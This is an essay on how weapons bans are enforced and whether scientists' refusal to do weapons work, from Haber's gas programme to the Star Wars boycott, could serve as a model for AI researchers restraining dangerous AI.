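# Scientists' refusal to build weapons, and whether AI researchers' refusal could restrain dangerous AI

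## How can scientists enforce a ban on weapons?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 forbid states even to own biological or chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids their use in war. These bans need enforcement, because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too. International inspectors help enforce the ban on chemical weapons, but the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors.

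Nobody can develop such weapons without trained scientists, though, so scientists have some power over them. If enough people with the necessary skills refuse the work, shun colleagues who accept it, or tell the public about it, a government may find the weapon slow, expensive or politically impossible to get. Some scientists have tried this since the First World War, while others built the weapons. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice about systems that could cause large-scale harm, and states have no treaty inspectors to send into one another's AI laboratories either.

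### Norms, taboos, stigma and law

A norm is a shared expectation about how people or states should behave. Unlike a treaty, it doesn't need a written text, signatures, a start date or a list of the states it binds.

A norm can exist before the law does. At a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in 1925, the American and Polish delegates called gas and germ warfare barbarous. Yet the conference's own legal committee could not agree that international law prohibited poison gas, as Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The obvious candidate for such a law was a treaty signed in Washington in 1922, but France had declined to ratify it and it never came into force. A Polish delegate said that the treaty amounted to a moral condemnation. The conference responded by drafting the Geneva Protocol, which put the condemnation into law. Its preamble states that "the general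 opinion of the civilized world" has condemned gas, and that the aim is a prohibition "binding alike the conscience and the practice of nations" (*Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, 1925, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross).

A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as shameful whatever the advantage. Laws usually leave more room to weigh the advantages. Under the Geneva Protocol, for example, a state could lawfully answer a gas attack with gas, but someone who considers gas taboo would object to using it even in retaliation.

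Stigma is the loss of standing people suffer for doing something others condemn. It is a penalty, whereas norms and taboos are rules. A court needs jurisdiction, a charge and proof to punish a scientist, while colleagues need only know what the scientist did and disapprove of it. Stigma is therefore easier to impose than a legal penalty, but it cannot punish work that nobody knows about, and it has little effect on scientists whose own circle approves.

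Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist in these weapons, distinguished a ban's norm from the legal rules that express it and the agreed procedures that put those rules into effect (*Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, 1998). Where states have a norm and rules but no procedures, he spoke of an "underdeveloped or outline regime". The BWC fits that description closely.

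### What the three treaties forbid

The Geneva Protocol forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It came into force in 1928, and by Zanders's count it had 146 parties in April 2025. It forbids only use, so a state could research, manufacture and stockpile gas without breaking it. It also bound the parties only towards one another. If one side broke it, the other could retaliate in kind, and it did not cover colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined. Many governments stated this in formal reservations, most of which they have since withdrawn. Most countries and legal scholars now regard the Protocol as customary law, which binds every state whether it signed or not.

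The BWC extends the ban on germ and toxin weapons to possession. States undertake never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). They must destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful purposes, help nobody else get them, and take national measures to prevent the work on their own territory. The words "under any circumstances" rule out retaliation as an excuse. Defensive research remains lawful, which makes it harder to say what a scientist should refuse. The treaty has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties.

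The CWC does the same for chemical weapons and goes further. It prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using them, and it obliges states to destroy their weapons and to destroy or convert the plants that made them (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons [OPCW], *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Each state must also enforce the ban against people and companies within its jurisdiction. The treaty came into force in 1997, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2023).

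### With inspectors and without

States may hold weapons they haven't declared, so a treaty needs verification, which is the declarations, inspections and monitoring that states use to check each other's compliance. Under the CWC, a new member has 30 days to declare what it holds. OPCW inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find on the ground. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, covering more than 2,000 industrial sites. These visits are cooperative. If cheating is suspected, any member can request a "challenge inspection", a surprise visit that the suspected state has no right to refuse. No state requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century.

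Even a working inspectorate can struggle to establish what weapons a country has. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and inspectors have been raising questions about its declarations since 2014. Only 7 of 26 such questions had been resolved by March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and over 100 sites may have been involved in the old government's programme. In January 2026 a team travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders had gone. Syrian officials said that they had left the base on Christmas Eve and had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard. Inspections do get results, though. In August 2026 inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former rulers had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in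 *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Experts who had worked on the Assad government's chemical weapons told the inspectors about the cylinders in interviews. Scientists with inside knowledge can therefore help inspectors enforce a ban, and what they disclose is more useful when inspectors have the right to enter the sites.

The BWC gives them no one like that. A member state that suspects a violation can consult the other members or ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request. Perry Robinson noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both found this acceptable in 1972, apparently for quite different reasons. States later added voluntary exchanges of information, and in 1995 they began to negotiate a binding agreement to verify compliance or promote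 it in some other way.

That effort failed, and a long deadlock followed. In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group, but progress has been modest. In August 2026 delegates were still settling the wording of a list of topics that future discussions of verification might cover, according to Richard Guthrie's meeting report, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

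### Dual use

Biology is hard to inspect partly because so much of its knowledge and equipment is dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and hostile ends. One example is epibatidine, a toxin from a frog native to South and Central America. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but they gave up because the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. It is more toxic than VX, a nerve agent developed as a weapon. In February 2026 five European governments announced that they had found epibatidine in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, and concluded that someone had poisoned him with it.

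Both conventions deal with this by defining a weapon by its purpose. The head of the OPCW told the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it came from a frog or was made in a laboratory. This definition works well as law, because nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison, but it is much harder to police. An inspector can find a substance and measure how much of it there is, but has to infer its purpose, which the people who work in the laboratory may know.

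As early as the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on chemical warfare concluded that research into new war gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised". The subcommittee meant supervision by states. Scientists are in a different position because they do the research themselves.

### What scientists can do

There are five main ways for scientists to act against a weapons programme:

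1. They can refuse the work, on grounds of conscience or professional duty, and so deprive the programme of skills that it cannot easily find elsewhere.
2. They can withdraw professional standing from colleagues who do it, through hiring, prizes, invitations and membership of learned societies, so that fewer people think the career worth having.
3. They can disclose a secret programme, which exposes the government behind it to protest at home and pressure from abroad.
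4. They can withhold or delay knowledge, by leaving a method unpublished or a line of research alone, so that anyone who wants the weapon has to work out the missing steps.
5. They can advise governments, which may give up a weapon once people they trust have told them that it is militarily useless or a danger to its owner.

Disclosing weapons research conflicts with withholding it, as the League of Nations found in the 1920s. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, proposed an appeal to the world's scientists to publish everything they discovered about poison gas. He reasoned that if every nation had the knowledge, none could gain a surprise advantage from it, and nations would be less likely to use gas. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it could suggest no way to get scientists to do this, and the commission in charge dropped the idea. The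 commission also doubted that the appeal would have worked, which seems fair because a published recipe helps the attacker as well as the defender.

In 1922 Cecil proposed a narrower plan, which Zanders describes. Experts would tell the public what the new weapons would do to people, without explaining how to make them. Four chemists and four bacteriologists sent in their views. The bacteriologists doubted that typhus, cholera or plague would be much use to an army, because nobody could measure or confine the spread. The League committee that collected the answers warned that scientific progress might change this. The scientists were willing to give advice, but governments controlled whether the public heard it, and the League never officially released the committee's report.

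### At home and abroad

The five acts also all work mainly on the scientist's own government. An American microbiologist who refuses to work on anthrax deprives only the United States of a researcher. An American learned society can shame its own members, but it has little influence over an unknown researcher in a closed institute abroad. Scientists can disclose only what they know, which is usually about their own country's programme.

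Refusal by a country's own scientists does not protect it from weapons built by its rivals. The League of Nations committee of 1924 feared that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could research new agents in secret, produce them in ordinary factories and attack a population that had no protection. If scientists in the threatened country refused to work on such weapons, they might even make things worse, because only the hostile neighbour would have them.

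Perry Robinson wrote of scientists' "double loyalty", to their country and to their science. These loyalties can conflict when a scientist refuses to build weapons. The scientist may believe that refusing serves humanity, while fellow citizens see it as disarming only their own side. The same double loyalty also gives scientists what influence they have abroad. They know their foreign counterparts, read the same journals and attend the same conferences, and some of them have access to ministers. The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, built on those connections. But such contacts restrain a foreign government only if its own scientists are willing to press it, or at least to talk, and can do so safely.

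Verification was meant to address cheating by foreign governments. Inspectors catch some of it, and they give an honest government some reason to believe that other governments are honest too. How much of this work can scientists do when there are no inspectors?

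## Does refusing matter if someone else will do the work?

A scientist who considers refusing weapons work will soon hear that someone else will take the job and the programme will go ahead anyway. If this replaceability argument is sound, refusing spares the scientist personal responsibility but protects nobody. That would be a problem for a ban without inspectors, because refusal is one of the few things that could still uphold it.

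### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the argument its best-known form in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but points out that the research will continue whatever George decides. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival without scruples, who will probably push the research harder than George would.

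A utilitarian judges acts by how much good or harm they do overall, and on that basis George should take the job. His family gains, and the research goes more slowly than it would under his rival. In an abridged version of his text, the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, Williams doubts that this is the right answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, separates his two objections. One is that utilitarians hold George responsible for what his rival would do as well as for what he does himself. The other concerns integrity. George's opposition to chemical warfare is one of the convictions he lives by, and a utilitarian expects him to set it aside whenever someone else's plans change which act would do the most good.

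Williams never disputed that the laboratory would get its chemist. He thought George could have a good reason to refuse even so.

Utilitarians can reply that George is being squeamish and putting his own feelings ahead of the people the weapons might kill. Williams thought this charge would persuade only those who already saw their feelings in a utilitarian way. Utilitarians can also look for further effects of refusing, such as the example George sets. Williams dismissed these too, since hardly anyone would hear of George's decision and other chemists had probably made up their minds. That seems right for an unknown graduate, but a famous scientist who refuses in public could influence others.

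The story also assumes that George would hold the research back from the inside. The biologist Jonathan King was sceptical of this kind of reasoning in the magazine *Science for the People* (1988). He expected university biologists to accept military money because they honestly believed it was better for them to have it than "some real militarists". He thought some would come to depend on it, and the armed forces could then recruit weapons researchers from among them. If King was right, George's taking the job to keep out someone worse would also add to the supply of people willing to do such work.

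### Glover's bandits

Another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, examined the argument on its own terms, by looking at consequences (Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*). He admitted that it is very hard to challenge for anyone who thinks only consequences count. But he distinguished "someone else will do it" from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

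Glover attacked the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of 100 baked beans. If each bandit stole a whole plate, each would clearly have harmed somebody. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit goes home believing he has done no harm, but the villagers have no lunch. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole harm, a rule he called the Principle of Divisibility. By the same reasoning, a technician who machines one valve for a large weapons programme cannot dismiss that contribution as nothing.

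But the principle doesn't give George a reason to refuse. If one bandit stays at home and a substitute takes his beans, the villagers are just as hungry. Glover therefore had to rely on the side effects of refusing. He wrote that "acts of moral independence" weaken social pressure and make people less reverent towards the powerful, so a refusal may make the next one easier. According to lecture notes from Pomona College (2021), he also worried that most people would use the argument that someone else will do it anyway to excuse terrible behaviour, and discussed whether those who understand it should keep it to themselves.

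One reply to Glover is that he considers only whether an act makes a difference to others. Someone who cares about fairness will say that unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody, a point made in an earlier set of notes from Pomona College (2019). If colleagues have made a sacrifice by giving up a post, a chemist who takes it is arguably treating them unfairly, whatever happens to the weapon.

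In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act that makes nothing worse by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In George's case, the set includes George and everyone who would have taken the post in his place. If all of them had refused, the laboratory would have had no chemist, so in practice much depends on how many of them there are.

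### How many people have to refuse?

Suppose that a programme has to fill *k* posts and that *N* people have the right skills. If a share *r* of them refuse, *N* × (1 − *r*) are still willing. The programme fails only if that number is smaller than *k*. Two invented programmes show how much the size of the pool matters:

| | Large pool | Small pool |
|---|---|---|
| People with the skills | 1,000 | 30 |
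| Posts to fill | 50 | 10 |
| Share who refuse | 90% | 80% |
| People still willing | 100 | 6 |
| Result | Fills every post twice over | Four people short |
| Refusals needed to stop it | 951 | 21 |

In the large pool, 900 people have refused without leaving the programme short of staff, whereas in the small pool the 21st refusal stops it. But the first person to refuse can't know whether 20 others will follow. A public pledge helps because people can see how many have already signed.

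Governments can respond by raising pay. The small programme needs only four more people, so it can go ahead if higher pay wins over four of the 24 who refused. Refusal would then have made the weapon more expensive without preventing it. Those four may not be hard to find, because people with mild doubts will probably give way before people with strong ones.

The programme can also train newcomers. If each of the six willing specialists can train one beginner in five years, the programme will then have twelve specialists, more than enough. The refusal will have delayed the work by up to five years, which could still be valuable if a war ends or a government changes in the meantime. If all 30 specialists refuse to teach as well as to work, the newcomers will have to learn the skills on their own, which could take much longer.

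### Skills that experts can't write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, like the ability to ride a bicycle. When building a weapon requires it, a good degree and a library are not enough, and there are far fewer people who could do the work than there are qualified scientists.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons are like this. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. A physicist new to the work needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn it properly. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the paper, reported that one designer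 had tried and failed to put what he knew into a secret textbook.

The history of the bomb supports them. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of designing one. Less than three years after the laboratory was first planned, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of the difficulties were practical, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain took five, even though its team included people who had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but still had no bomb in 1991, after about fifteen years of trying. An Israeli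 air raid on its reactor had set it back, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also report a serious shortage of skilled people.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Much of the time went on producing uranium and plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work would have taken on its own. Some of the American designers were opposing a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress judgement that only testing teaches. They also worked on sophisticated warheads, and cruder bombs leave more room for error. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that in the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, though they did not have to build it.

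The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all eventually got the bomb. France and China seem to have done so without help from anyone who had already designed one, by putting very large numbers of people to work on it. So if the people with tacit knowledge refuse to help, they can make the work harder for a determined government, but they probably can't stop it.

People learn to design warheads inside weapons laboratories, so the small pool of specialists consists largely of people who have already agreed to the work. It's hard to imagine 80 per cent of them refusing to continue. Refusal has a better chance before a country has trained its specialists, while it is still recruiting from ordinary physics departments.

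Biological weapons programmes have faced similar obstacles. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded from the American and Soviet programmes that a state could gather the necessary information and experts and still fail. Success also depended on management, and on whether working conditions let people build on one another's knowledge. The same factors held back South Africa's programme and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make germ weapons. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of her views, even a thorough understanding of a germ's civilian uses does not easily turn into the ability to make a weapon of it. She thought that AI didn't remove this barrier, because new tools require new expertise, but AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

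Secrecy adds to such a programme's difficulties by limiting what colleagues can tell one another. It should also make refusal more effective. A government that has signed the BWC can't advertise for germ weapons specialists. It has to find people who will do the work and keep quiet about it, and everyone it approaches who says no knows that the government asked.

### Physicists and the atomic bomb

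Apart from its effect on labour, refusal can damage a programme's public legitimacy, meaning the belief among voters and legislators that it is sensible and decent. The labour supply depends on who is still willing to do the work, however obscure they are, while legitimacy depends more on who has refused and how many people hear about it. Refusals by nuclear physicists have tested both effects.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the American and British bomb project because he feared that Germany would get there first. He resigned after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up long before, according to his own account, quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. The head of the British team saw a thick security file that made Rotblat out to be a spy, and the authorities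 forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was going (Pugwash History, *Rotblat*, 2009).

The project lost one scientist among thousands and tested its bomb in July 1945. His departure couldn't affect the project's legitimacy either, because the public knew nothing about it. At the time he was in much the same position as George, and his influence came later, when he could speak openly.

Other scientists on the project objected without refusing to work. In June 1945 a committee of seven at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, recommended to the government that the bomb be demonstrated on uninhabited ground before any use against Japan. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. On 17 July the physicist Leo Szilard, who had earlier urged colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission, and 68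 others at the laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the surrender terms in detail and rejected them (Gronlund, 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*).

The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks later. The petitioners had little left to bargain with, because the project had tested a working bomb the day before the date on their petition. They could not appeal to the public either, since the project was secret. If they had threatened to stop work two years earlier, they might have caused a real delay, but most of them still feared a German bomb then.

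In April 1957, eighteen West German scientists publicly declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted nuclear arms for the country's new army and had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. The scientists, who became known as the Göttingen Eighteen, included the Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg.

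West Germany never built a bomb of its own, but nobody can tell how far the Eighteen were responsible, because the government never tried to recruit replacements for them. The journalist Steve Nadis gave them too much credit when he later wrote in *Science for the People* that their protest "completely killed" a German bomb programme. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the immediate dispute was about arming its forces with American ones. The Eighteen lost that dispute in 1958, when parliament voted to equip the army for nuclear weapons, with the United States keeping control of the warheads. The declaration had a clearer effect on public opinion, because it helped to start a large protest movement.

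### The Star Wars boycott

The best test of the replaceability argument comes from the 1980s, when both the objectors and the government published figures. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to devise a shield against nuclear missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars. In the summer of 1985 John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money.

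By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and the organisers counted majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 1986). At the 20 top-ranked departments, 57 per cent of the faculty signed. The number of signatories eventually passed 12,000 worldwide, according to Nadis.

The boycott failed to leave SDI short of researchers. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the SDI office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could afford to fund only a tenth of them (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). On those figures, the office could have spent its money even if nine out of ten applicants had withdrawn. James Ionson, the office's chief scientist, said most signers worked in fields that SDI didn't need. He had an interest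 in saying so, but figures from the universities partly support him. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985, but the petition had made less headway among the engineers. Physics Today reported that between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

Refusing to work on SDI was easiest for the people the programme needed least. Those it needed most worked in government and industrial laboratories, and few of them could choose who paid for their research. For some, signing the pledge might have amounted to promising to resign. Critics in these laboratories therefore wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI, but did not promise to refuse the work.

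The boycott may have lowered the quality of the research. Ionson had been told to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country. When many of them declined, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That may be true of routine work, but it is doubtful for work that depends on rare skills.

The organisers had wanted to deny the program legitimacy from the start. Signatories of the pledge warned that researchers who took part would "give legitimacy to this program" while its managers sought support in Congress, according to the text published by the American Physical Society. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today in 1985 that every application for SDI funds would convey an implicit scientific endorsement to Congress, whatever disclaimers came with it. On this view, refusal could matter even though the office had plenty of other applicants,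 because a less distinguished substitute could do the research but could not supply the same endorsement.

There are signs that the signature campaign worked. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, said in 1985 that only a few diehards opposed it. A year later he admitted that the campaign was "having a lot of impact". Congress tried to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion that Reagan wanted for 1988. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut credited the campaign with convincing many members of Congress.

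But a congressional aide told Nadis that he could not say how much of the change was due to the boycott, and there were other likely causes. In a 1986 poll, 98 per cent of National Academy of Sciences members in the most relevant fields said that SDI could not effectively defend the population. In April 1987 an American Physical Society study estimated that scientists would need at least ten years of hard work to find out whether lasers and similar weapons might stop a missile attack. People could accept these technical judgements without having any view on refusal. The general public was harder to persuade. In January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans thought that a Star Wars system could work, and 58 per cent still thought so in November, several months into the boycott.

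Physicists were less united than one might assume from the number of signatures. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 54 per cent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed, yet 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many therefore opposed the programme but not the kind of work the pledge asked them to refuse. Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, though deeply concerned about the programme's goals, urged extreme caution about restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*).

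SDI outlasted the boycott as a much larger research programme, but it never became a working weapons system, as Slayton notes in *Discursive Choices*. By early 1987, few of its supporters or opponents expected it to survive Reagan's presidency in the same form, according to Physics Today (1987). In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and shifted its focus to shorter-range missiles.

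## Who made poison gas and germ weapons unacceptable?

The physicists who boycotted Star Wars had to convince their colleagues that the work was wrong, whereas a chemist asked to make nerve gas today can refuse more easily because a taboo already exists. Chemists mostly didn't create that taboo. Germany's leading chemists built gas weapons during the First World War, and in 1926 the main chemical society in the United States campaigned against the treaty that banned their use.

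### Experts and campaigners

Political scientists have two main theories of how small groups of people change what governments find acceptable. One theory is about experts. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters to policy. Its members share four things:

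1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes a problem and what would solve it;
3. standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
4. a policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Such a community has influence because other people are uncertain. A minister who doesn't understand what is happening to the ozone layer can't tell what is in the national interest, and has to ask an expert. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international agencies, their influence can last.

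A whole profession is not an epistemic community by this definition. Chemists share training and knowledge, but they can disagree completely about what chemistry is for. Haas also said that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American epistemic community with a key role in developing nuclear arms control. The Pugwash scientists may be another such community.

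The other theory is about campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs. They need strong convictions and an organisation to work from, but no particular expertise. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) gave the example of Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker. What he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

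Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. In the second, cascade, other governments copy the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform or want to look respectable. In the third, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. The cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Many norms never reach the cascade stage, and Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had a good theory of why a cascade starts when it does.

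### A ban on a weapon that did not exist

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed any. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that most delegates accepted the ban because they didn't think it mattered much. The Hague conferences also banned poison, with no real discussion. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) took this as a sign that the norm was already so well established that nobody felt a need to justify it. Military manuals had long treated poisoning as the mark of a criminal rather than a soldier, because it was treacherous and invisible. In *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, Moon (2008) found that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on this older taboo.

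The United States rejected the ban on gas shells, but a member of its delegation noticed that other people had begun to "attach odium" to the American position.

Price argues mainly that the taboo doesn't follow from what gas does to people. Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including 90,000 to 100,000 deaths, according to Distillations' *A Brief History of Chemical War* (2015). Artillery killed far more people but remained an accepted weapon. Soldiers could also protect themselves better against gas than against most other new weapons. Price and Tannenwald rejected the idea that governments gave up gas because it was useless, since armies had often judged it useful. Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain the restraint either. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, even though it would have worked very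 well there and, they argued, Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas.

They put more weight on a series of accidents. The ban of 1899 gave later diplomats something to reaffirm. The Treaty of Versailles cited the earlier prohibition when it denied gas to Germany, the Washington treaty of 1922 built on Versailles, and the Geneva Protocol built on Washington. At each step governments could tell themselves that they were not agreeing to anything new. Even during the First World War, the ban restrained governments somewhat. France and Britain at first forbade shells filled with phosgene, a gas deadlier than chlorine, and France allowed them only when its position at Verdun looked critical in February 1916.

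After the war, the gas lobby unintentionally helped its opponents by exaggerating the danger of gas. Chemical manufacturers did this to get tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did it to avoid being shut down. In March 1921 the New York Times used reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service for a headline about a poison that killed anyone touched by three drops. Opponents of gas were telling equally frightening stories, and the public, hearing the same thing from both sides, wanted a ban.

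At the Washington conference, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode them and won a complete ban on using it first.

Diplomats added germ weapons to the ban on poison gas almost as an afterthought, and no movement of microbiologists had asked them to. At Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed only to stop the export of gas. France suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland had germ warfare added, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Until then, germ warfare had been little more than German agents infecting horses and other livestock, and the League of Nations' bacteriologists had doubted its military value.

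Price is convincing about how much luck was involved, but his argument can be taken too far. Price and Tannenwald thought that the treaties of the 1920s would have been unlikely without the ban of 1899, but nobody can test that claim. The effects of gas surely mattered too. General John Pershing had commanded the American army in France and could compare gas with the shelling he had seen. He called chemical warfare a "cruel, unfair and improper use of science".

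### Haber and his critics

Fritz Haber, who ran the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, volunteered to help the war ministry. He realised that chlorine, being heavier than air, would sink into the trenches that protected soldiers from shells, and that Germany's chemical industry could supply it with little adaptation. Some officers objected that gas was unchivalrous. Haber replied that it was more humane than other weapons because it would shorten the war.

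On 22 April 1915 he watched German troops release nearly 170 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. Within a day the British commander asked London for similar weapons.

About 1,000 scientists were working on gas for Germany by the end of the war, according to *The Scientist as Expert* (Szöllösi-Janze, 2017). Haber's institute had some 2,000 staff, and six of its nine departments worked on using gas for attack. Two of the scientists who joined his gas troops later objected to atomic weapons. Otto Hahn was one of the Göttingen Eighteen, and James Franck led the Chicago committee that urged restraint with the atomic bomb.

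Max Born, another of the Eighteen, refused every invitation to work on gas but did other war work, developing radio equipment for aircraft. His refusal made no visible difference to the gas programme because so many other scientists were willing to work on it.

Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist working in Zurich, wrote against gas warfare in the Red Cross's journal in 1919. Haber accused him of harming Germany at its weakest moment. Having a post in a neutral country probably helped Staudinger speak out.

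Haber kept his standing. The Allies briefly listed him as a war criminal. He received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which made cheap fertiliser possible, and he ran his institute until 1933, when Hitler's government ordered the removal of Jews from the civil service. In 1937 the Chemical Society in London honoured him with a memorial lecture, although his gas had killed British soldiers. The Nobel Prize doesn't show that chemists approved of gas, since it was for ammonia, but it does suggest that gas carried little stigma among them.

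His standing also helped him continue the work. The peace treaty required Germany to give up gas, but Haber arranged for his institute's pharmacology department to move into a government institute for agriculture. Szöllösi-Janze found that scientists there used secret army money to develop war gases under cover of pest control research.

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the humanitarian case for gas in his book *Callinicus* (1925). He had breathed chlorine in wartime experiments and had no institutional interest in defending gas. He argued that gas disabled far more people than it killed and could shorten wars. Supporters of gas often said that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3 per cent of gas casualties, figures that an EBSCO encyclopedia article repeats.

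These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Little was known then about the lasting damage from gas. Many of the soldiers had masks and training, which the people of a bombed city would not have had. Armies used gas alongside shells, often to drive men out of shelter, so gas may have contributed to some of the deaths attributed to shelling.

### The American Chemical Society and the Senate

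In 1922 the US Senate approved the Washington treaty, including its ban on gas, by 72 votes to none. Four years later the Senate did not vote on the Geneva Protocol, and the American Chemical Society was one of the main reasons.

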